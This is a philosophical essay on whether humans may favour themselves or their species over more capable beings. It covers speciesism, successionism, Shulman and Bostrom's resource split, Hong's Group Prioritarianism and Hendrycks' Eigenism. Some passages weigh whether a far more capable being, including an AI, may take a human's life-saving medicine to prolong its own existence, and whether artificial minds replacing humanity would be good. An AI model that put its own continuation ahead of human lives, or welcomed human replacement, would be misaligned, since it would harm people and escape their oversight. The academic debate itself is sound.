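Philosophers often describe this with terms from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A person has a *liberty* to do something when she has no duty not to do it. She has a *claim-right* when someone else has a duty to her. Two shoppers who spot the last loaf in a bakery both have a liberty to pick it up, because neither has a duty to leave it for the other. Once one of them pays for it, she has a claim-right, and the other has a duty to leave it alone. An agent-centred prerogative is only a liberty, so the woman's prerogative doesn't make it wrong for the being to take her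 medicine.

A theory of self-defence faces what Lang calls the Symmetry Problem if it permits an attacker to fight back against his victim. Theories that appeal to liability avoid this problem in ordinary cases. If Albert attacks Betty, he is liable and she isn't, so he may not shoot her when she defends herself.

When neither party is liable, though, Quong accepts a kind of symmetry. He describes a careful driver whose car skids on ice towards a pedestrian. McMahan holds that the driver is liable because he chose to take the small risk that comes with driving. Quong thinks this is too harsh on someone who drove as he should, and sees the driver and the pedestrian as two innocent people in a tragic conflict. In his view, the pedestrian may kill the driver to save herself, but doing so infringes the driver's rights.

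This seems a fair description of two people who are about equally strong. Each has a chance, and neither has done wrong. It is much less satisfactory when one is far more capable, because giving both the same permission then has nearly the same result as giving it only to the stronger one.

Steinhoff argues in *Self-Defense as Claim Right, Liberty, and Act-Specific Agent-Relative Prerogative* that a mere liberty to defend oneself can't explain why forbidding the victims of an attack to fight back would wrong them. They must also have a claim-right. The woman likewise needs a claim-right to keep her medicine. If she had only a liberty to keep it, the being could lock the dose in a safe while she slept without violating that liberty.

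Even a claim-right might not hold against a much greater loss. *Authority and Harm* explains that many philosophers think a person's right not to be harmed can be overridden when harming her prevents much greater harm to others. For example, it seems permissible to divert a trolley from five people towards one, but not from five towards four. The gap between the being's loss and the woman's is much wider than that.

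The means principle protects her more than this, because the being would be using her property. Most people think it wrong to push someone in front of a trolley even to save five. But a restriction that outweighs five lives may not outweigh a million, and one being's future, if long enough, could also outweigh the restriction.

If her right were overridden, she might be worse off in one respect than if she had had only a liberty. *Authority and Harm* describes a prominent but disputed view, called Immunity, that nobody may use force against someone who is justified in infringing their rights. On that view, she may not use force to stop the being from taking her medicine, whereas with only a liberty she would have been allowed to try.

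### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualism offers a way to argue for both her permission and the being's duty to hold back. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Nagel used a similar test for political institutions in *Equality and Partiality* (1991). He held that people care about everyone impartially but also especially about their own lives, and that a legitimate arrangement must respect both concerns. Someone could therefore reject an arrangement for giving her interests too little weight or for demanding too much of her.

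The woman could reasonably reject the principle that the stronger party may take whatever it needs. She could do so even though she would lose the fight, because the test concerns reasons, not bargaining power. A contract between purely self-interested parties is different, because a being with nothing to fear from her would have no motive to sign it.

A better principle for her is that people may keep what they need to live and others may not take it from them. Unlike the prerogative, this gives the being a duty not to take what she needs. The being also benefits, because its own medicine is safe from her and everyone else. A being with plans for the next thousand years may benefit from this security even more than she does, unless it is powerful enough to protect its property without anyone's cooperation.

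The being could still object that it loses a thousand years under the principle, whereas she would lose only forty by yielding. If we compare complaints one person at a time, as Taurek compares losses, the being's complaint is larger. She can reply that a principle requiring her to hand over the medicine and die is too demanding. Her reply is a serious one under Nagel's test, but the test doesn't establish that it defeats the being's objection.

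Nagel thought that when people's circumstances are unequal enough, there may be no arrangement that all of them have to accept. The poor might reasonably refuse to wait for gradual change, and the rich might reasonably refuse a revolution. If the same is true of the woman and the being, she doesn't have to hand over the medicine, but no agreed principle requires the being to leave it with her.

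## From oneself to one's own kind

Suppose the last dose belongs to a pharmacist who isn't ill. The woman and the being both need it, and he has never met either of them. On Parfit's view, the woman's permission to put her own life first doesn't extend to him. But perhaps he may favour her because they are both human and the being is not.

A permission to favour oneself doesn't imply that one may favour one's own kind, or that humanity as a whole may put its survival before that of more capable beings, though many people assume it does. Scheffler's prerogative depends on what an agent would have to sacrifice, and the pharmacist sacrifices nothing. White's argument concerns each person's responsibility for her own life. If everyone on Earth needed the medicine and kept their own dose, each would be using their own permission, and nobody would have to care about the human species. Someone who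 favours human strangers, or who wants there to be humans long after her death, needs a further argument.

### Important to whom?

Bernard Williams, who had defended George's integrity against utilitarianism, defended favouring humans in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He first rejects a bad reason for it. During the Renaissance, almost everyone assumed that human beings had some definite importance in the universe. Petrarch's followers celebrated human excellence. Luther thought humans wretched, but he also thought that God cared enormously about their wretchedness. Bertrand Russell, who dwelt on how tiny and short-lived we are, may have made a similar assumption, since nothing can be insignificant to the universe unless things can be significant to it. (Frank Ramsey said that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends, and Williams suggests this was perhaps because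 he weighed 240 pounds.)

Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view, so humans neither have nor lack cosmic importance. But they are important from the human point of view. People who put humans first therefore needn't claim that humans matter more than other creatures in an absolute sense. They may mean only that humans matter more to *them*, just as a man who rescues his friend needn't think she is the best person in the building.

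Critics reply that this preference needs a reason and is a prejudice without one. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer calls it speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. He thinks that when we decide how to treat a creature, we should look at its actual characteristics, such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams points out that we don't normally do this. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking how self-aware they are.

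He also asks why self-awareness should be morally relevant if being human is not. If it is relevant because we value it, the same is true of being human. If the world is simply better for containing self-aware beings, whoever values them, then we are appealing to cosmic importance again. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that humanity needs a defence and rationality doesn't. But it only puts the two on an equal footing, and doesn't show that either is a good reason.

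Singer answers differently because, as a utilitarian, he thinks that what ultimately matters is how well or badly creatures' lives go. Utilitarians often try to correct our narrower sympathies by imagining an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thinks that taking on all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who let it guide them would annihilate the planet if they could.

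Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu both object that this applies only to utilitarians who count suffering and ignore happiness. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams with a passage from Dostoevsky in which Ivan Karamazov asks his brother whether he would build a happy world on the torture of one child. Grau thinks an observer who felt all the world's pain would be too tormented for its pleasures to console him. That may be true of anyone with a human mind, but it doesn't show that the observer's verdict would be right, just as a surgeon's fainting at the sight of blood doesn't show that operations are bad for patients. Williams is more convincing when he says that nobody could care equally about all suffering and stay sane. That is a reason to limit our concern, but it doesn't show that we should limit it to our own species rather than, say, our own street.

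### Which side are you on?

Williams says that the only moral question about our relations with animals is how we should treat them, because they can't argue back. More capable beings could argue back, and he imagines several kinds of aliens to see what difference this would make.

If aliens want to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate anyone's rights. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that if a tiger attacked him he would defend himself, not his right. Benevolent aliens are a harder case if their faces seethe with what look like worms and they want to live closely with us. He also imagines aliens who are reasonably good-looking, kind, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. Experience has taught them that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities.

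Williams expects humans to split into collaborators, who would appeal to principles that humans and aliens share, and resisters, who would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. He thinks loyalty to our species is an ethical concept we already use whenever we give someone special consideration because she is human. We seldom spell it out, because no other creature on Earth could make the same appeal on behalf of its own kind.

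Williams then imagines that the aliens decide our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He doesn't claim the collaborators would have to agree. But if they were reluctant, he doesn't see how they could be sure their reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

Singer's answer, which Grau quotes, is "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could see no alternative to removing humanity. But if there were no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should overcome the instinct to side with our species. Savulescu, who is less definite, says that self-interest could justify resistance even if morality required people to give up their lives, just as it might justify a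 soldier's desertion. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether someone who believes in universal moral principles could defend resistance on moral grounds.

A collaborator could join the resistance without any special loyalty to humans if she believes in an agent-centred prerogative. The principle that everyone may, within limits, refuse to die for the sake of a better world is universal, and the aliens could accept it and rely on it themselves. If she believes in agent-centred restrictions, she could also say that the aliens would wrong people by killing them. Williams overlooks these possibilities when he suggests that people who try to transcend the human point of view could end up with no objection to their own removal.

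But the prerogative doesn't cover everything the resisters might want to defend. If the aliens painlessly sterilised everyone and let them live out their lives in comfort, a man of ninety-five with no family would lose very little. He might still fight, because he wants people to be telling jokes in Basque two hundred years from now. He could perhaps say that this has become his ground project. But if he only started caring about it last week, he needs something like loyalty to his species to explain why it is worth fighting for.

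### The analogy with racism

A racist can also say that he is loyal to his own kind. Williams thinks the cases differ because few racists have supposed that merely mentioning someone's race gave a reason for anything. When they had to justify themselves, they falsely claimed that black people were less intelligent or had weaker morals. "She's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such claims. Williams admits that favoring humans could still be a prejudice, and a critic could say that the lack of supporting claims shows how deep the prejudice goes.

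Savulescu replies that the difference is a historical accident, since a racist could treat race as a basic reason without making false claims about intelligence. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, he, Jonathan Pugh and Guy Kahane suggest an explanation for the accident. The victims of racism could understand what racists said and demand a justification. But as far as we know, only humans can understand the claim that someone is human, so nobody outside our group has ever asked us to justify favouring it.

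Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and that a fact about us can be deep without being necessary. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't help the pharmacist. If a racist stopped lying about intelligence and just said he preferred his own race, he would be more honest but just as wrong. The pharmacist has to explain why his own bare preference is any better.

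Savulescu also doubts that people care about species. He changes the burning building so that the human beings inside are permanently unconscious, and expects us to feel much less pressure to send every fire engine. He concludes that we value *persons*, meaning beings with capacities such as self-consciousness and autonomy. Species membership, he says, is only a matter of genetic structure or of who can breed with whom. He thinks we would hardly mind if we found out that half the population was made of silicon instead of carbon.

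Grau replies that the relevant idea of a human being is the everyday one, which is much older than genetics. Our silicon neighbours would count as human in that sense, so it's no surprise that we wouldn't mind. He adds that our practices often show respect for humanity as such. For instance, we don't eat our dead, though a corpse has no self-consciousness.

Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, also defends Williams against Savulescu and argues that there is nothing obviously wrong with being a speciesist. She contrasts two approaches to questions about new technology. One relies on familiar terms such as rights, duties, benefits and harms, while the other also involves asking what it means to be human. According to Grau, she too thinks Williams isn't using a simple biological concept.

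The everyday concept of a human being lets Williams answer the silicon example, but it makes the boundary less useful to the pharmacist. If the silicon people are human because they have gone to school with us and wept at our funerals, a far more capable being that had done the same might be human too. The woman's being human would then give him no reason to favour her over that being. He would have a better reason to favour her over a visitor from another galaxy than over a being that grew up among us.

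The philosopher Kieran Setiya defends a related position in *Humanism* (2019). He argues that we have a reason to care about human beings that doesn't apply to other animals, and that human beings have rights against us that other animals lack. His view gives people born with severe cognitive disabilities the same worth as everyone else, which is an advantage over testing individuals for rationality, since they might fail the test. The view also appeals to the woman, because a test that ranks some humans below others for reasoning less well might rank all humans below the being.

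However, the comparison with animals doesn't settle her case. Even if being human gives her rights that a sheep lacks, the being might have the same rights for another reason, such as its ability to answer for what it does. To justify preferring her to the being, the pharmacist needs the stronger claim that he has a reason to care about humans that doesn't apply to any non-human, however much like a person it is.

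### What people say they would do

Savulescu's claim that people really value personhood is partly a claim about psychology. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, tested a claim of this kind in six studies with 2,217 participants. If people put humans first only because humans have more advanced minds, they should care about as much for an animal with an equally advanced mind. The researchers described animals whose mental capacities equalled or exceeded those of the humans they were compared with. In two studies these were the capacities of particular individuals, and in another they were typical of the whole species. Most participants prioritized the humans in both cases.

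Participants still gave more weight to individuals with greater mental capacities, other things being equal. Caviola and colleagues also found that many participants thought members of every species should put their own species first, while some thought humans were more valuable in an absolute sense. The first view is close to the loyalty Williams describes, and it would allow the more capable being to favour its own kind. The second is the belief in cosmic importance that he rejects.

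Caviola and Wilks (2025), in *Becoming speciesist*, likewise report that moral psychology research has found that people rely on both species and cognitive capacities when they make moral judgements. So Williams seems right that people treat being human as a reason, and Savulescu seems right that they also care about minds.

We can be less certain how people would react to a real being far more capable than they are, because someone who reads that a pig reasons better than a human may still picture an ordinary pig. A survey also can't show that the preference is justified, any more than a survey in a racist society could justify racism. But the results do rule out the defence that people who put humans first are only responding to intelligence and would willingly give priority to anything more intelligent.

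### Cohen on keeping what we have

The left-wing political philosopher G. A. Cohen described a reason to keep human beings as they are, even if they aren't the best beings available. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, explain that he defended a bias in favour of retaining what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. He calls this attitude *particular valuing*. Suppose we could build a more beautiful Great Pyramid, but only on the site of the old one, which we would have to demolish. Cohen's view may give us sufficient reason to leave the old one alone.

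Cohen distinguishes it from *personal valuing*, which depends on a thing's relation to the person who values it. A family might keep a battered dining table because a grandfather made it, even if nobody else would want it. Cohen thinks we can value humanity in both ways. He wouldn't want genetic engineers to remove all our bad features, perhaps not even envy, partly because they belong to the package we cherish. We have reason to preserve human beings because they have a certain kind of value, and further reason because "they are us".

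Cohen's first reason applies to the aliens too, since anyone who sees what is valuable about the pyramid has a reason not to knock it down, but his second applies only to us. Neither is absolute. Cohen accepts that it may be right to replace something valuable if the new thing is good enough, though we should still mourn the loss. His conservatism is therefore a good answer to someone who wants to replace humanity with something slightly better. It doesn't settle what the pharmacist should do, because the woman and the being both already exist, and the world would lose something valuable if either died.

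The pharmacist could appeal to "they are us", but Pugh and colleagues recognise that a racist could say the same. They think partiality is reasonable only when it rests on a relationship that is itself worth valuing. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* draws on Hurka's defence of favouring one's compatriots to identify such a relationship. Hurka asks whether people have a history together and whether it has produced anything good. A former SS soldier has a history with his comrade, but it was evil, so it doesn't justify any special loyalty. An exact copy of a man's wife would have all her good qualities, but he wouldn't have spent his life with the copy. Compatriots who have never met may still have created a national health service together, which Hurka thinks can justify a weaker partiality.

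Humans also share a history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons and produced science, art and a good deal of welfare. On this view, the pharmacist may favour the woman because of that history and not because of her chromosomes. This answers the charge of racism better than Williams does, but not completely. Members of a race may also share a history that has produced wonderful music and literature, and most people would still think it wrong to decide by race who gets the medicine. Pugh and colleagues call their account a sketch, and note that Cottingham and Scheffler both doubt whether reasonable partiality can extend to all of humanity.

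### How far partiality can go

Pugh and colleagues compare two rescues from a burning building to see how strong the partiality might be. In the first, we can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent extraterrestrial who is a person. They think we must save the extraterrestrial. In the second, the human is a person too, and they find it plausible that we may choose the human. Partiality to humanity would then work as a tie-breaker. McMahan is sceptical even of this, but says such partiality could at most justify doing "marginally more" for our own species.

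If the being would lose a thousand years and the woman forty, there is no tie, so a tie-breaker doesn't help her. The pharmacist should then give the dose to the being, unless losing the rest of one's life counts the same for everyone, however long it would have been.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu go further in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*. They imagine a choice between saving humanity and saving an alien civilisation that is objectively more valuable. They think it plausible that we may save humanity "at least up to a point", which they don't specify, just as a person may sometimes put her family before the general good.

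This goes well beyond breaking ties, since the alien civilisation is more valuable. It makes partiality more like Scheffler's multiplier, with one number for oneself and presumably a lower one for a stranger of one's own species. If the pharmacist may count human losses at 1.1 times their real size, he may save the woman's forty years instead of a being's forty-four, but not instead of a thousand. He would need a multiplier of 25 for that, and then he could also let twenty-five extraterrestrials die, each with forty years left, to save one human he had never met. If the extraterrestrials were as thoughtful and friendly as his neighbours, this would be very hard to defend.

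So the pharmacist isn't permitted to do nearly as much for the woman as she may do for herself. This seems right, since she may do so much largely because she is the one who would die. Choosing between humanity and an alien civilisation is different, at least for people alive at the time, because their own lives, families and projects would also be at stake. These may justify most of what partiality to the species seems to justify.

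### Successionism

Successionists hold that humans should accept, or even welcome, their replacement by more advanced artificial minds. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training machines by trial and error), has argued that we should expect this to happen. He reasons that humanity has no single government that could settle on a different course, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent agents will tend to gain resources and power. Sutton thinks we can choose to see such machines as our offspring and be proud of them.

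Even if his predictions are all correct, they don't show that succession would be good. Everyone expects to die, but nobody has a duty to be pleased about it. The moral case depends on the comparison with offspring, which supports less than successionists need. Parents often hope their daughter will surpass them, but that hope doesn't entitle her to throw them out of their house. Pride in one's offspring is also a form of partiality. Someone who welcomes these machines because they are *ours* has the same kind of reason as someone who rejects them because they aren't human, and the two disagree about which relationship matters.

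A successionist could appeal to the machines' superiority instead. Grau quotes Savulescu as saying that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". But a weak partiality may not justify letting superior beings die once they exist and have something to lose, whereas deciding not to create them harms nobody. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu accept in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* that partiality may therefore be strong enough to justify refusing to replace humans with superior successors, even if this would clearly be better from an impartial perspective. They add that Robert Adams made a similar suggestion in 1979. On this view, the best time to refuse is before the successors exist, as Agar also recommended for post-persons.

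The same view gives a reason to object to sudden replacement, but perhaps little reason to object to gradual replacement. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu compare humanity to a person who changes completely over a lifetime but stays the same person because each stage is closely connected to the next. If every generation altered itself a little, the last might have almost nothing in common with us, but the history that justifies our partiality would be unbroken. Artificial minds that had learned from human books and worked beside humans for centuries might belong to that history too.

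Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that the usual case for delaying AI rests on speciesism. That case treats a future in which artificial minds replace us as an enormous loss. But if those minds would lead lives as good as ours, an impartialist has no reason to care that they aren't human. Some people on the forum where he argued this replied that they are biased towards humans and see nothing wrong with it.

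That reply is honest, but being open about a bias doesn't justify it, so the reply needs the kind of defence that Williams, and Pugh and his colleagues, try to give. Opponents of succession may also concede too much. Someone who doubts that artificial minds would have any well-being can object to a future without humans on impartial grounds. And if the machines took over by killing people, anyone who accepts a restriction on killing could object, whatever the victims' species. Barnett's charge is strongest against people who accept that the machines would flourish and that nobody would die early, but still think the end of humanity would be a catastrophe. They seem to need either partiality to humanity or Cohen's conservatism.

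People who put themselves first may not want to delay AI. If AI could cure a woman's illness within five years and she has six to live, she has a strong selfish reason to hurry, even if hurrying makes it less likely that humans will exist in a thousand years. Someone who cares most about the species should tell her to wait. Her permission to favour herself and a permission to favour humanity would then support opposite choices.

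It isn't clear how many people in AI are successionists. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has estimated how many AI professionals think human extinction would be acceptable or even good, but he based his figures on his memory of conversations. His acquaintances aren't a random sample, so the estimates are evidence that some professionals hold such views, but not of how common the views are.

Anyone who wants to yield to a more capable being may give up only what is their own. The woman may give the being her own medicine but not her neighbour's. Likewise, a successionist who thinks the machines deserve his place may step aside, but his admiration for them doesn't entitle him to give up anyone else's place.

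## Theories that secure the less capable a share

Humans and more capable beings could split land, electricity and money, unlike the dose of medicine that the woman and the being each need whole. Some philosophers have tried to secure humans a share of these resources by changing how we divide resources or value outcomes, without permitting anyone to favor herself. If they succeed, humans could keep a share even if everyone always had to do what was best.

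### A ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more well-being from resources than humans do.

| Policy | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

Shulman and Bostrom consider dividing resources so that 99.99 per cent go to digital minds that benefit from them far more than humans do, and 0.01 per cent go to humans. A utilitarian would most like to give the digital minds everything, but should find this split about 99.99 per cent as good. Ordinary humans would most like to keep everything, yet Shulman and Bostrom think the split may be at least 90 per cent as desirable to them.

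Both sides can get nearly everything they want because they value extra resources differently. A utilitarian can use twice the resources to support twice as many happy minds, but someone who already has a comfortable home and good doctors gains little from another fortune. Shulman and Bostrom also expect digital minds to make the world vastly richer. If the world became a million times richer, a ten-thousandth of its resources would be a hundred times everything people have today. Without that growth, C would be a catastrophe, since a ten-thousandth of today's resources would support only about 800,000 people at today's standard of living.

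Suppose the utilitarian and the humans each have an even chance of imposing their favourite policy. If each side scores its own favourite at 100 and the other's at roughly zero, the gamble is worth about 50 to both. C is worth 99.99 to the utilitarian and about 90 to the humans, so both should prefer it to the gamble. Shulman and Bostrom add that C hedges against moral error and reflects the variety of moral views people hold. They would also include measures against producing misery on a huge scale, even at some loss to humans, because preventing such misery is a high priority in almost every moral view.

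The agreement would be harder to keep than to make, because once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism implies that they should have the last ten-thousandth too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the agreement and will design their successors to want the same. They compare this to protecting other minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

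But it may be wrong to design minds so that they will consent. Many people would object if parents engineered a child's genes to give her particular loyalties. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave the matter to nature. They add that a designed mind might have no hidden wishes that the designed ones would frustrate. But having to choose a mind's preferences doesn't entitle programmers to choose in their own favour, just as having to give a verdict doesn't entitle a judge to choose one that enriches her.

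*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers about utilitarians at AI companies, objects that reserving a "sliver" for humans still reveals utilitarian priorities. Nobody can control the future precisely, so utilitarians may have to choose between guaranteeing human survival and getting close to maximum well-being. The figures in C support this worry. A utilitarian loses only 0.01 per cent of what she wants under C, so the human share is worth very little to her. If guaranteeing it added a one-in-a-thousand risk that super-beneficiaries would never exist, she would rather drop the guarantee.

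This is a good objection to relying on utilitarians to protect humans. It's less fair to Shulman and Bostrom, who offer C as a compromise between moral views and don't claim that the utilitarian view is correct.

### Why most theories favour replacement

Hong wants to show that the best outcome includes humans, so that nobody has to compromise to keep them. He assumes for the sake of argument that only well-being is valuable and that people must always bring about the best outcome. He doesn't think these assumptions are obviously true, but thinks it would be a shame if only people who rejected them could be on "Team Humanity".

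He needs to avoid a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times her well-being. According to the principle, replacing her with those ten makes the world better. In a world of a hundred humans, we could repeat this exchange a hundred times, improving the world each time, so the best of the resulting worlds would have no humans left.

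Utilitarians have to accept this, because each exchange multiplies the well-being in question by a thousand. So do people who care about average well-being, because the average rises.

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but on a common version of their view, the exchange is still an improvement. This version adds up the square roots of everyone's well-being. A human with 1 unit contributes 1, and a super-beneficiary with 100 units contributes 10, so ten of them contribute 100. That makes the exchange a hundredfold improvement instead of a thousandfold one. Even if well-being above the best human level counted for nothing, ten very happy beings would still count for more than one.

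Another view is that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. The super-beneficiaries wouldn't otherwise have existed, so on this view creating them doesn't make them better off. Hong thinks this blocks Beneficent Replacement. However, it makes worlds with different inhabitants impossible to rank, so it can't show that a world of super-beneficiaries alone is worse than one they share with humans. It also implies that using up the environment isn't worse than conserving it, if the choice changes which people are born later. A weaker version treats benefits to particular people as one consideration among several, but then the super-beneficiaries' happiness may outweigh those benefits.

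### Fairness between groups

Hong's solution, Group Prioritarianism, gives priority to badly off groups as well as, or instead of, badly off individuals. One of his examples is a choice between a nature reserve and a shopping mall. The reserve would let a hundred polar bears live with 5 units of well-being each a year. The mall would give a thousand people 1 extra unit each a year but wipe out the bears. The mall would produce twice as much well-being, yet many people would save the bears. Hong suggests that this is because it is unfair to take everything from a group that already has so little.

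If *W*ₕ is the total well-being of humans and *W*ₛ that of super-beneficiaries, the value of the outcome is

*g*(*W*ₕ) + *g*(*W*ₛ)

where *g* is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. The more well-being a group already has, the less another unit adds.

Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and humans get 1 unit of well-being from each while more capable beings get 100.

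| Resources for humans | Human well-being | Others' well-being | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 9,900 | 9,901 | 100.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9,000 | 9,010 | 98.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,050 | 77.8 |

Maximising the total leaves humans with nothing, while maximising the sum of the square roots leaves them with about 1 unit. If the others get *k* times as much from each unit as humans do, the square-root rule gives humans a share of 1/(1 + *k*). Hong's own examples use larger values of *k*, with humans getting about 0.1 per cent when *k* is 1,000 and about 0.01 per cent when it is 10,000.

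Hong finds it striking that the last figure is the one Shulman and Bostrom chose. But the match depends on his choice of the square root and a gap of 10,000, so it doesn't independently support their figure. If *g* is the natural logarithm instead, each group gets half, however efficient the others become. Both functions are reasonable ways of giving priority to the worse off, and Hong gives no reason to prefer either. The theory therefore guarantees humans a share but doesn't determine whether it is half of everything or almost nothing.

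It doesn't guarantee humans enough to live on either. If the others were a million times as efficient, the square root would leave humans about a millionth of the resources. That might be plenty in a rich enough universe, but in a poor one it might not keep a single person alive.

### Which groups count

The size of the share also depends on how we divide individuals into groups. Hong's theory turns back into ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a group of one, and into something like utilitarianism if humans and super-beneficiaries form a single group. Either way, it favours replacement again.

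Hong suggests that a group counts if belonging to it helps explain large differences in well-being. Humans and super-beneficiaries easily qualify, but people whose surnames begin with K don't. He admits this isn't a complete theory and says we have to rely partly on our judgements about which redistributions would be improvements. For example, we can dismiss the group of people exactly as well off as Bob, because nobody thinks moving resources to them just for being in that group would make things better.

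That is a sensible way to rule out silly groups. But someone who thinks we should give everything to the super-beneficiaries doesn't share the judgement that humans deserve priority, and Hong's method gives her no reason to adopt it.

The super-beneficiaries may not be one group either. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. If there are ninety-nine kinds of digital mind and each counts separately, the logarithm gives humans 1 per cent instead of half. Humans could try to recover some of the loss by dividing themselves into groups too, but then the shares would depend on how many groups each side divided itself into.

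Hong sees a related danger in creating new groups. A single group with 1,000 units contributes about 32 under the square root, while two groups with 500 each contribute about 45 between them. A government could therefore seem to improve the world by mildly oppressing bald people until they became a separate group. To prevent this, he holds that we can't rank populations that contain different groups. Creating a new group then never makes the world better, so there is no reason to create super-beneficiaries.

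Unfortunately, on Hong's view, creating a new group never makes the world worse either. Oppressing the bald until they become a new group isn't a change for the worse. More seriously, his view implies that a world in which super-beneficiaries have replaced us is worse than one in which they share with us, but not worse than one in which nobody created them. If engineers had to choose between building beings that would wipe us out and building nothing, his theory would give them no reason to choose the second option.

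Hong also discusses a small group of extremely happy royals and a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If the vast population has more total well-being than the royals, as it may, his theory may favour creating one more royal with a mediocre life over doubling the well-being of everyone in the vast population. He considers measuring a group's welfare so that numbers count for less, but he is also prepared to accept the result, since insects might outnumber us as we outnumber the royals, and a theory that always favoured the larger group might require us to give everything to the insects.

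The size of the groups could be fatal for the woman with the medicine. If the being is the only one of its kind, its group has far less total well-being than eight billion humans. Group Prioritarianism then gives extra weight to the being, which already has more years to lose. The theory protects an individual human only when humanity is the poorer group.

### Eigenism

Hong still thinks everyone should rank outcomes in the same way. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, gives that up. He proposes that each agent should add up everyone's well-being after weighting it by how closely they are connected to that agent. For an agent *u*, the value of an outcome is the sum, over every being *i*, of

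*c*ᵤ(*i*) × *w*(*i*)

where *c* is connectedness and *w* is well-being. If connectedness is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, the result is egoism. If it is 1 for every being that has well-being, the result is utilitarianism. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between.

Hendrycks designed the theory for artificial minds first. If a program makes a thousand identical copies of itself and someone deletes 999 of them, it isn't clear whether the deletion is a massacre or almost no loss. He compares it to shredding all but one of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which leaves the play intact. He concludes that a self is a pattern of information, such as memories, values and relationships, and that other beings can carry parts of it.

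To measure connectedness, he divides the pattern into pieces and gives each being credit for the pieces it carries. Beings that carry the same piece share the credit equally, an idea he takes from Lloyd Shapley's work on dividing the rewards of a joint effort. If the pieces are independent of one another, the formula is

*c*ᵤ(*i*) = (1/*H*(*u*)) × Σ *H*(*X*)/*n*(*X*)

Here *H*(*u*) is the amount of information in the whole pattern, *H*(*X*) is the amount in piece *X*, and *n*(*X*) is the number of beings that carry it. The sum covers the pieces that *i* shares with *u*.

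Suppose the woman's pattern contains 100 bits. Sixty are unique to her, she shares 20 with her husband, and the remaining 20 are common to all eight billion people. She gets credit for the 60 unique bits and half of the 20 she shares with her husband, so her connectedness to herself is about 0.7. Her connectedness to him is 0.1. A stranger gets credit for one eight-billionth of the 20 common bits, so her well-being counts about 28 billion times as much as the stranger's.

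Hendrycks estimates connectedness for a typical person from things like shared time and conversation, assuming that a close AI companion is sentient. He calls the results illustrative.

| Being | Connectedness |
|---|---|
| Oneself | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| Only child | 0.085 |
| Close AI companion | 0.070 |
| Foreign stranger | 0.00000000000063 |

Hendrycks also applies the theory to communities. Suppose the mayor of Chicago could sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a mind whose bliss is thousands of times more intense than ours. If the bliss outweighed the pleasure people take in the parks, a utilitarian would have to approve. He thinks the mayor would betray the city, because her job is to look after its shared history and projects, and the new mind has almost no connection to them.

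He argues that large numbers of newcomers wouldn't change this. If they have only generic information in common with the city, they share the credit for it with everyone else, so their total connectedness is limited no matter how many arrive. If they are also less happy than the residents, they make things worse on his measure by taking some of that credit from happier people.

This works against trillions of barely happy minds, but it's much less effective against blissful ones. If the newcomers are happier than the residents, things get better when they take over some of the credit. Suppose generic information makes up a tenth of the city's pattern, and the newcomers share all of it and are a thousand times as happy as the residents. If enough of them arrived, their well-being would count for about a hundred times as much as that of everyone already there, and the mayor might have to sell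 the parks after all.

Hendrycks hopes that Eigenism could also lead more capable machines to protect us. If a machine shares years of private history with a particular person, harming her destroys part of its own pattern. Hendrycks calls building such ties "identity engineering". The ties would give the machine a reason to care about her, but perhaps not a strong enough one. If the being's connectedness to itself is 0.577 and to the woman 0.07, its thousand years count as 577 and her forty as 2.8, so it would have a strong reason to take her medicine unless something else held it back. Hendrycks suggests that other machines would distrust one that discarded weaker partners, and that machines with human companions would defend humans. Both hopes are reasonable, but they depend on how the other machines behave.

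### Adelstein's objections

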